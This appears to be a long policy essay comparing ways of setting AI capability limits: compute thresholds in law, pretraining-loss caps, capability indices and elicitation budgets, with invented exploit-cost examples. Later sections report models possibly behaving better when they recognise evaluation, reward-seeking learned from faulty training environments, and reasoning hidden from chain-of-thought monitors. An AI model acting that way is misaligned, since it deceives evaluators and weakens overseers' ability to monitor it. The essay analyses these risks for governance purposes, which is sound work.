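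The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in them could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although estimates of how quickly horizons double changed by less than 10%. Equal ratios between horizons also don't represent equal progress. According to Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, it is much easier for a model to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

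METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. If a model can't do a task on any budget, there is no costly success to count for less, and someone extrapolating a curve from software tasks could wrongly conclude that a larger budget would be enough.

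### Matching the measure to the harm

Whether to discount a costly success depends mainly on how many successes the harm requires and how quickly they have to come.

| What the harm depends on | Example | Suitable way of counting |
|---|---|---|
| One success | Making a pathogen that spreads on its own | Peak measure, up to the largest budget a likely attacker has |
| Many successes | Ransom attacks on thousands of companies | Fixed-budget measure, with a budget based on the profit per target |
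| Speed with limited hardware | AI research that outpaces oversight | Efficiency-weighted measure that charges for the scarce resource |

When one success is enough to cause the harm, a costly system should count in full if a likely attacker can afford it. A gradual discount makes sense only if the evaluator is unsure what attackers can spend. If there is a 30% chance that somebody with the necessary $10 million wants to cause the harm, the evaluator can reduce the expected harm accordingly. This discount is based on an estimate about attackers, so it wouldn't change if the attack cost $9 million and the same people could afford it.

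Ransom attacks work more like a business. If the average victim pays $20,000, an attack that costs $10 is profitable even if it works only once in a thousand attempts, while one that costs $5,000 has to work more than a quarter of the time. A lower cost or a higher success rate makes more companies worth attacking, so for these attacks the capability measure should include efficiency.

Penalizing expensive successes may be the wrong approach for harms that depend on speed. If a water company will repair a flaw within seven days, the evaluator should count only attacks that succeed within that time. The Navier–Stokes run cost millions but would have met that deadline. A penalty for spending would lower its score, even though an equally fast attack could still succeed before the repair.

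Some harms belong in different rows depending on whether the targets share a weakness. An attacker who wants to disable 10,000 water companies must succeed 10,000 times if each company uses different software. If they all use the same pump software, one $10 million exploit might work on all of them, at $1,000 per company. In that case the evaluator should use the peak measure, even though the attacker wants many victims.

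## Training compute and pretraining loss as limits

An evaluator can't measure what an attack costs until somebody has trained the model. Governments and developers also want limits they can apply earlier, which must use something they can know before testing begins. Laws in Europe and the United States use training compute. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed basing shared limits for all developers on pretraining loss. A developer that trains efficiently can build a better model before it reaches a compute limit, but it reaches a loss limit with less compute than its rivals need.

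### Compute thresholds in law

| Law | Training compute | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | The developer must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it |
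| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 FLOP | Similar duties for large developers, which must report safety incidents within 72 hours |

None of these laws requires a developer to stop when it crosses the threshold. Performing 10^26 operations would take about 32,000 Nvidia H100 processors three months, if each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

Suppose two developers train models that are equally good at hacking. One uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the other has better methods and uses 3 × 10^25. California's threshold covers only the first model, although the second is at least as dangerous and other people could reproduce it more cheaply. The threshold also misses more capable models as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, the first developer could match its own model with 10^26 FLOP a year later and with about 3 ×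 10^25 the year after that. The law would then not cover a model as capable as one it covered two years earlier.

These thresholds also ignore the compute used to run a model. If MIRI's estimate is right, a developer could cut a model's training compute from just above the American threshold to just above the European one, and a well-funded user could still do as much with it by using about 25 times as much inference compute.

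Defenders of compute thresholds, including Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, usually treat training compute as only a first filter before capability tests. It suits that job because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and it doesn't depend on how hard evaluators try to bring out a model's abilities. The filter also spares universities and small companies from rules meant for the largest developers. The EU law allows for mistakes in both directions, since a developer can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model that used less than 10^25 FLOP as posing such a risk.

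The defence works only if the filter is set low enough to catch dangerous models, because the law may not require anyone to examine a model it misses. A low filter may also catch harmless models, but then the developer only pays for some unnecessary tests and paperwork.

### Most Claude models released in 2026

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders overestimate how much compute the company uses. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, and some took considerably less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) adds that McCandlish confirmed the totals include reinforcement learning.

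The statement covers only "most" models, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN. Those models may still bring Anthropic under the American laws. But a rule that applies to each model separately would miss several of its products, some of which were near the frontier when they came out.

McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expects it to continue as AI systems take over more of the research. IT之家 also reports that, in McCandlish's view, an incident involving Hugging Face fell outside the rules because they relied only on a compute threshold of 10^26. Anthropic described that threshold as a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25, though it expects the change to affect Anthropic more than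 most of its competitors.

That would help for a while. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a tenfold cut would offset about two years of progress, and the regulator would then have to cut again. Each cut would also cover more models that pose little danger. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, goes further than McCandlish. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he thinks a developer that put no limits on its research might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single training run. It would still need enormous compute for experiments and synthetic data, which a limit on single runs doesn't cover.

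The news also affects proposals for international agreements, such as Plan A, which backslashN mentions. Plan A would make advances in algorithms public, on the assumption that monitors could watch every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier training needs less computation than the plan's designers thought, smaller clusters that nobody watches become a problem sooner. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities require. He guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods discovered since then cut the computation needed by a factor of three. If so, a newcomer with those methods would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it.

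### Prediction as compression

A limit on pretraining loss applies equally to efficient developers because loss measures the result of pretraining, not the computation used. Two models with the same loss on the same text are equally close to the limit, even if one took ten times as much computation to train. Ajeya Cotra of METR called pretraining loss a natural metric to set limits on. Another METR employee, who posts as Tenobrus, considered it a clear improvement on compute because much of the recent speed-up in AI research seems to come from using computation more efficiently.

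The loss for a passage of N tokens is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all the tokens before it), summed over the N tokens.

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If it always gave that token a probability of one half, the loss would be −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. OpenAI calls the loss log-perplexity. Perplexity is e^L, which is 2 in this case.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argues that modern AI mostly harnesses intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on an enormous amount of data. Prediction and compression are equivalent because a good code gives short labels to likely tokens and long ones to unlikely tokens. A token with probability p takes about −log₂(p) bits. At a loss of 0.904 nats per token, a million tokens compress to about 163 kilobytes, and at 0.732 to about 132 kilobytes. These figures exclude the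 model itself, which is vastly larger than the file. To save the extra 31 kilobytes, the stronger model has to find regularities that the weaker one missed. In computer code, for instance, it might have to work out what a function does to predict how the next one will use it.

The idea that compression leads to intelligence goes back at least to Hutter. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested it on about thirty public language models and found that average benchmark scores rose almost linearly as compression improved. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, questioned whether this relation is linear for programming. Even if it is curved, a developer could use loss to forecast ability, provided the relation stayed the same across model generations.

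### The limits that OpenAI proposed

Pachocki's essay gives OpenAI's own log-perplexity figures for the first time. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and is below 0.8 for newer models, one of which began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. 机器之心 reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November.

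Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be and warns that current tests may not cover them. Meanwhile, developers' methods for checking models' behaviour, such as monitoring the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers), will probably get worse. Pachocki therefore proposes shared limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Then they would agree on the next limit.

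The proposal gives no number for the first limit and no date (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the proposal immediately.

Loss has several practical advantages as a limit. It summarises broad ability in one number and doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary benchmarks do. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so they would have some warning before they built the finished system. It would still work if AI systems did most of the research. A compute limit would miss a burst of advances in pretraining, which Pachocki thinks could come as early as 2027. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that AI itself would contribute to those advances.

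Pachocki also admits that OpenAI had only a small amount of held-out text to measure with, and that writing out a chain of thought doesn't lower a model's perplexity, although it can let the model solve a hard problem it would otherwise fail. Of the four ways of counting, loss is a fixed-budget measure with a very small budget, because the model gets one pass through its network for each token and no time to reason. It doesn't directly measure what the same model could do with 50 million tokens.

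There is also no established connection between a particular loss and a particular danger. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit of 0.70 would therefore be a guess about where danger might start. By contrast, a threshold on a test of laboratory skills is at least based on a harm that somebody has described.

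### The sudden fall in 2026

How soon a limit would matter depends on how quickly loss is falling. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models on held-out code from the company's codebase. In their fit of two straight lines, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

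Starting from the unreleased model at 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four months at the new rate. At the old rate, reaching 0.70 would take about a year and a half, and reaching 0.68 would take almost two and a half years. Developers therefore have either a few months or a couple of years to agree on a first limit, depending on which rate holds.

The new rate may be temporary. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research and then used computing power it already had. If so, the average over the whole record may be a better guide than the last few months. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.065 a year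 from GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to the unreleased model in November 2026. At that rate, the 0.68 to 0.7 window would be six to ten months away.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI tested its models on code, and developers have trained recent models more heavily on code, so loss on code might have dropped faster than loss on other text. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the graph may not correct for this. The token change can't explain a bend in 2026, but it makes the early part of the curve less reliable. Mowshowitz considers an artefact possible but unlikely.

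Anthropic's figures give some support to that view. When Kaplan replied to OpenAI in December, Anthropic published its own losses, on a different scale. They fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. Between April and November 2026, they fell from 0.250 to 0.225, or about 0.043 a year. Anthropic's progress also sped up, but by a factor of about 2.4, compared with seven for OpenAI. This makes it unlikely that OpenAI's curve is only an artefact. It also suggests that much of OpenAI's speedup was specific to OpenAI, as gw's explanation would predict.

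### What loss leaves out

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, partly because loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write working code. The table gives OpenAI's loss figures and the models' scores on Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. 机器之心 reports both sets of figures.

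| Model | Log-perplexity | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. An agreed loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

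GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4, and Mowshowitz observes that the two differ little in loss. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining and from teaching models to reason. The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models were on the rise. A regulator who tracked only OpenAI's loss would have seen very slow progress during one of the fastest periods of improvement on record.

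The opposite happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell much faster but capability indices didn't speed up as much. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested on 5 December that the reason may be that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If a new model predicts text much better than its predecessor but gains less from reasoning at length, its loss would drop sharply, while its scores on benchmarks that allow long reasoning would rise only at the usual rate. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a research note. If it is right, neither loss nor an index can replace a performance curve, because each describes a model at a different budget.

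A limit on loss therefore can't work alone, and Pachocki accepts this with the phrase "and other measurements". The disagreement is about how much such a limit would contribute.

### How much a cap would slow progress

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (30 November 2026), Ivanov tried to measure how quickly finished models improve when the loss of their base models stays the same. A base model is the model after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. Open-weight models are easier to study this way because anyone can measure the base model's loss.

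Ivanov used 19 open-weight reasoning models that came out between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion weights. He measured their losses on text that had appeared after all of them finished training, and corrected for differences in how they divide it into tokens. Then he fitted an equation of the form

index score = a + b × (log-perplexity) + c × (release date).

The coefficient c measures how much scores rise each year among models with equal loss. Its estimated value is 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. Over the same period, the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. The rise at equal loss was 52% of that rate, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

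If the result applied everywhere, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Over two years, models would gain about 14 points with the cap and 27 without it. Ivanov says a cap would still have value, since halving the speed is better than doing nothing and might even be the right amount.

The equation explains 90% of the variation between the models' scores. Ivanov got similar results with code, web pages and a mixture of other material, and took this as a sign that Ord's worry about code matters less than it might seem. That is reassuring about the 52%, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's own curve would have the same shape on ordinary prose.

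Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to closed frontier models, especially once a cap had made later training and inference compute the only ways to improve. Developers would then presumably put more money and people into both, and progress at a fixed loss could exceed 6.9 points a year. Anthropic's history suggests it can, since its Sonnet models gained 10.5 points in the eight months from June 2024 with no change in loss, or about 16 points a year. But those months included the first gains from teaching Claude to reason at length, a discovery a developer can make only once.

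There is also reason to think 52% is too high. Some developers of open-weight models train them on the outputs of stronger closed models, as Moonshot reportedly did with Kimi K3. This raises the finished model's score without changing the base model's loss, so Ivanov's equation counts the gain as progress at fixed loss. If a cap held back the closed models too, open-weight developers would gain less from training on their outputs.

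### Comparing developers and preventing manipulation

Everyone under a common limit has to measure loss the same way. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that they currently don't. OpenAI reports loss per token, and Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so each Anthropic token contains less information and is easier to predict.

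Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, with a total −ln p of 12. One divides the passage into 10 tokens and has a loss of 1.2 per token, while the other divides it into 15 and has a loss of 0.8. They predict the passage equally well, but the second appears much closer to a limit of 0.7. A naive rule based on loss per token would have put Anthropic at a disadvantage.

The solution is to divide the total loss by the number of characters or bytes in the text, because that number doesn't depend on the model. Several people at OpenAI replied that this adjustment was easy and that the essay wasn't a specific proposal. Davidmanheim accepted that the essay's wording allowed for the adjustment, but thought a company acting in good faith shouldn't leave its competitors to explain why a rule needs adjusting to be fair.

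Developers would also need to measure loss on the same text. OpenAI's test uses its own private code, which it presumably doesn't want to give to competitors. Losses on different text aren't comparable. Claude 1's loss of 0.313 is far below anything OpenAI has reported, yet nobody thinks Anthropic was three years ahead in March 2023. Mowshowitz suggests that the figures needn't be comparable between companies at first, because each company's own trend is already informative. Those trends are enough for tracking progress, but a common limit requires an outsider to hold the text and run the test.

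The bigger worry is that developers would make their loss look worse than it is. A company wants a high score on an ordinary benchmark and may be tempted to train on the questions, but under a limit on loss it would want its model to predict the test text badly. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that can never write the letter Z. The model gives that token a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite on any text that contains a Z, but it could still be extremely capable.

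A less extreme trick would be to halve all of a model's probabilities and assign the rest to a token that never occurs. This would add ln 2, or 0.69, to the loss, raising a model's loss from 0.68 to 1.37, which is worse than GPT-3.5's. The developer could undo the change with one line of code. An auditor would easily notice this trick, but Kaplan's examples, as 机器之心 reports them, are harder to classify as cheating. A developer could change how it shrinks the updates to the model near the end of training, add a second training objective alongside prediction, or switch to text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage instead of predicting the next token. Each of these changes has legitimate uses and could raise the measured loss without making the finished model much worse.

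Kaplan's main point is that a bad pretraining loss barely hurts a company's business, because customers never see the loss or pay for it. By contrast, a company that wants a low score on a capability index has to either make its product worse or lie about the results. Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI policy researcher who commented on Davidmanheim's post, also thinks it must be easy to raise perplexity with little damage to the abilities a developer cares about. Davidmanheim replied that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but most other plausible measures would be easier to distort.

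Both could be right. Loss is hard to improve by accident or by training for the test, so it is a trustworthy measure while no limit depends on it. It becomes much less trustworthy once a company has to stop training at a loss of 0.70, and auditors would then have to inspect the training process as well as the result.

### Whether a cap would make models safer

Even an honest developer would put its effort elsewhere under a cap. Kaplan expects companies to use smaller, cheaper base models and much more reinforcement learning, perhaps with some ordinary next-token prediction added at that stage. They would also keep looking for better training methods. Lorica and Stein-Perlman both see this as a weakness, because a company that spent a two-year pause improving its algorithms could make a very large jump when the pause ended. Stein-Perlman would rather limit companies' total computation or make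 them wait before deploying new models.

Kaplan argues that heavier reinforcement learning could be more dangerous than better pretraining. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, each with its own way of awarding points. If one rewards the wrong thing, intense training teaches the model to pursue points at the expense of what its developers wanted. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic linked some recent incidents to faulty environments.

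Anthropic also compared four models that went through later training at about the same time. An automated audit scored each model for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better.

| Model, from smallest to largest base | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Kaplan considers this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness that it was being evaluated, so it may have behaved better when it recognised a test. Four models from one company are also too few to separate the effect of pretraining from other differences between small and large models. And the comparison doesn't vary the amount of reinforcement learning, which would increase under a cap.

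OpenAI is instead worried that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors with less to read. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that lower loss and this ability consistently go together, and asks all frontier companies to publish the relation for their own models. Kaplan accepts much of this. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought had become somewhat harder to read, and Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. But Kaplan replies that better pretraining can also help the monitoring models, and concludes that capping pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning uncapped is the riskier course.

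Pretraining loss measures what a model can do in one pass per token, without writing anything down. This makes it a poor guide to the hardest task a model can complete with a large inference budget, but a promising guide to how much work a model could do out of a monitor's sight. If that hidden work is the danger, a developer could test how much unwritten reasoning its monitoring can handle and set the limit at the loss where models exceed that amount. Some design changes would complicate this by letting a model do more hidden computation per token. draganover cites a report that Astra passes text through the same layers repeatedly, and argues that such changes can increase unwritten reasoning further.

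### Capability indices

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished system. One is a capability index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The method comes from the statistics of school examinations, where students may sit different papers and examiners still want to put them on one scale. In a simple version, the model's expected score on a benchmark is

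1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and s is how sharply results on it separate strong models from weak ones. A statistical procedure finds the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known results at once. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that this tolerates gaps, so a model can get a score without taking every test. Anthropic introduced its own version, which includes internal benchmarks, with Claude Mythos Preview.

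Suppose s is 0.1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, one 20 points above it scores 88%, and one 50 points above it scores 99.3%. Another 10 points of capability would raise that last score by only 0.4 percentage points. Old benchmarks therefore stop distinguishing between new models, and the index constantly needs harder benchmarks. The same ceiling problem made loss attractive to OpenAI.

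A capability index rises whether a model improves through better pretraining, more reinforcement learning or longer reasoning, so a company can't avoid a threshold set on the index by moving its effort from one to another. Compute wasted in training doesn't raise the score. By combining index scores with estimates of training compute, researchers at Epoch AI can separate the gains that came from more computation from those that came from better software. A regulator could use the same calculation to decide how often to lower a compute threshold.

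But an index is an average, and two models with the same score could differ greatly in their knowledge of virology. A developer also can't calculate the score until the model is finished, and by then staff may already be using the model for research. Anthropic's unreleased model from November scores 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best public model. An index limit that applied only at release would not cover the unreleased model.

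Kaplan's other proposals address this. Anthropic would track how well models evade monitors in internal tests, how much AI speeds up the company's research and how far people remain involved. Both companies have promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with similar access to employees, who could test models before release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also suggested waiting some days after training a new model before using it for research on AI capabilities. These measures more directly address the danger both companies say they want to avoid, AI systems improving their successors without human oversight, but they are harder to express as a single number that two competitors could compare.

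An index also needs a stated budget for testing. Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in the configurations available to the public. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 3 points, and this difference in configuration could explain some of that lead. If a common limit were set at 178, between the two models' scores, the choice of configuration might decide which company had to stop.

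## Four ways of counting applied to the same systems

Every capability score, including an index score, depends on how evaluators run the model. Developers and regulators already have rules about how much effort evaluators should put into drawing out a model's capabilities, but few include a number.

### What current rules require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes close to a peak measure. Evaluators test a version of the model that almost never refuses, at the "highest-capability tier of system settings" and with the best available software around it. They try to approximate the most that attackers could get out of the model, and OpenAI treats the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The framework doesn't specify how many tokens, dollars or tries the tests should use.

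Anthropic's most recent *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the attackers more fully. The table compares the two companies' main thresholds, none of which gives a number of attempts.

| Threshold | Actor | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical weapons (High) | "Novice" actors with a basic technical background | None |
| OpenAI, hacking (Critical) | None | None |
| OpenAI, self-improving AI (Critical) | None | None, but one test is AI progress at five times its 2024 speed |
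| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | None |
| Anthropic, new chemical and biological weapons | A "well-resourced team" | For example, "millions of dollars available" |
| Anthropic, automated AI research | Anthropic itself | "Within a factor of 5" of its human researchers |

Under OpenAI's hacking threshold, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. An exploit that cost $10 million counts as much as one that cost $10. Cost matters earlier, when OpenAI decides which dangers to track. A danger qualifies only if it could not be caused with older tools at that scale, by that actor "or for that cost".

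Suppose Anthropic's researchers cost $1 billion a year. Under its price limit, a model that could do all their work for $4 billion would cross the threshold, but one that needed $6 billion wouldn't. The more expensive model might still meet Anthropic's second test, which is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, regardless of what Anthropic paid for it.

Between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic also used a fourfold increase in "effective compute" as one of its triggers for a new round of tests. This measure counts better algorithms as if they were additional training computation, so doubling both the computation and the efficiency of the algorithms would trigger testing. A developer therefore couldn't delay testing by improving its algorithms, as it can to stay under a limit on raw FLOP, but the measure didn't include inference compute. A version of Anthropic's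 *Responsible Scaling Policy* from that period also allowed lighter safeguards for models "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but didn't specify how far that was.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1 of a policy built around critical capability levels. In version 3.0, the level for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons referred to attackers with low to medium resources. A level for AI research covered models that could automate a team's work at roughly comparable cost. Neither level included a figure for resources or cost, or a number of tries. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, which amounts to a safety margin. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, objects that the company still relies on its own judgement with little external accountability.

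The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, deals with test budgets more directly. Under the Code, a risk assessment should include "the computing resources available at inference", where these are reasonably foreseeable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the Code's appendix on elicitation, which requires evaluators to match what likely misusers could do and how people will use the model, for example by adjusting the computation it gets. The Code leaves the developer to decide who those misusers are and what they can spend. In practice, developers vary the token limit in hacking tests, and some biology test results are reported as pass@5, which is how often at least one of five tries succeeds.

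### How OpenAI applied its threshold to Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. It paused any work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first OpenAI model to do so.

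Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Because of contamination concerns, OpenAI built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. In expert-led tests, it also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack.

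ThaiCERT, a Thai computer security body, reports that Astra succeeded nearly 40% of the time using about 75,000 tokens, while Sol succeeded around 12% of the time using nearly 140,000. If those token counts are averages per try, Astra needed about 190,000 tokens per success and Sol about 1.2 million. That sixfold difference matters to anyone paying for an attack, but OpenAI's threshold doesn't account for it.

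OpenAI may change this. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework, but the September assessment still used the 2025 wording.

### Four invented systems

The four systems below are invented. Each might help someone disable a water company's pumps, and the threshold is a 50% chance of producing a working exploit against one company. Users can test each exploit on their own copy of the pump software.

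- The table stores exploits for 300 published flaws and costs almost nothing to consult. It is useless against a company that has repaired those flaws.
- The searcher succeeds once in 1,000 tries, at $50 a try.
- The learner always fails until somebody shows it 200 worked examples, after which it is as good as the agent. Specialists charge $20 an example, so teaching it costs $4,000.
- The agent succeeds on 40% of its tries, at $5 a try.

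The agent's figures are realistic. At Astra's public price of $50 per million output tokens, 75,000 tokens cost $3.75.

The searcher gets 20 tries for $1,000 and 20,000 tries for $1 million. If tries are independent, it has about a 2% chance of at least one success with the smaller budget, and about a one in 500 million chance of failing every try with the larger one. The next table applies the four ways of counting, with a limit of $100 per success for the efficiency-weighted measure.

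| System | Peak measure, up to $1 million | Fixed budget of $1,000 | At most $100 per success | Performance curve: budget for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table, flaws unrepaired | Crosses | Crosses | Crosses | Under $1 |
| Table, flaws repaired | Below | Below | Below | None |
| Searcher | Crosses | Below (2%) | Below ($50,000) | About $34,650 |
| Learner | Crosses if taught | Below | Below for one attack | About $4,010 |
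| Agent | Crosses | Crosses | Crosses ($12.50) | $10 |

The peak measure rates the searcher and the agent the same, although $1 million would buy about 20 exploits from the searcher and 80,000 from the agent. If the only people who want to attack the company have $1,000 each, the result for the searcher is a false alarm. The measure can also miss the learner's capability, because an evaluator who spends the whole $1 million on new prompts and repeated tries, without teaching the learner, will see only failures.

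With a fixed budget of $1,000, the evaluator misses both the searcher and the learner. That is a serious mistake if a criminal gang has $50,000, since the gang would have a 63% chance of success with the searcher and would almost certainly succeed with the learner.

The efficiency-weighted measure happens to give the same verdicts as the fixed budget, but it fails for a different reason, since it ignores whether anyone can afford the total cost. A government that needs one exploit won't care that the searcher is inefficient. The verdict on the learner also depends on how many attacks the evaluator assumes. The $4,000 spent on teaching makes a single success far too expensive to count, but spreading it over 46 successes brings the cost of each to just under $100.

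The performance curve makes none of these mistakes because it gives no verdict.

### After a tenfold fall in price

Suppose computation becomes ten times cheaper, so that the searcher costs $5 a try and the agent 50 cents. With $1,000, the searcher gets 200 tries and has an 18% chance of succeeding. Its cost per success drops to $5,000. The fixed-budget and efficiency-weighted measures both still put it below the threshold, although the chance of success for somebody with $1,000 has risen ninefold. A second tenfold fall in price would raise that chance to 86%, which would put the searcher above the threshold on the fixed-budget measure but not on the efficiency-weighted one, because each success would still cost $500.

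The peak verdict on the searcher doesn't change either, even though the attack has become affordable to many more people. The curve shows the budget needed for a 50% chance of success falling from $34,650 to $3,465.

The learner hardly gets cheaper, because most of its cost is the specialists' time, so the price of expertise can matter more than the price of computation. If another AI system could write the examples for a tenth of the price, teaching would cost $400 and the learner would cross the threshold at $1,000.

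A developer also has to notice that the price has fallen. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for reassessing an existing model after a significant change in how the company deploys it, such as releasing the weights, but its examples don't include price cuts. They may fit better in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under European and Californian law. In it, OpenAI commits to recording foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting a risk "may no longer hold". For the searcher, one such condition could be a price of $1.44 a try, because $1,000 would then buy 693 tries and an even chance of success.

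### How developers could exploit each rule

The easiest way to game a peak measure is to stop testing early. Suppose the evaluator gives the searcher five tries at each of 20 companies. There is about a 90% chance that all 100 tries will fail, and the developer could then report a pass@5 of zero as the model's peak.

Ruling out the danger with 95% confidence is expensive. An evaluator who sees only failures has to spend about 4.3 times what an attacker would need for an even chance of success, or $4.3 million per target if the attacker has $1 million. Many developers would rather not pay this, and those who don't can honestly say only that they haven't ruled the danger out.

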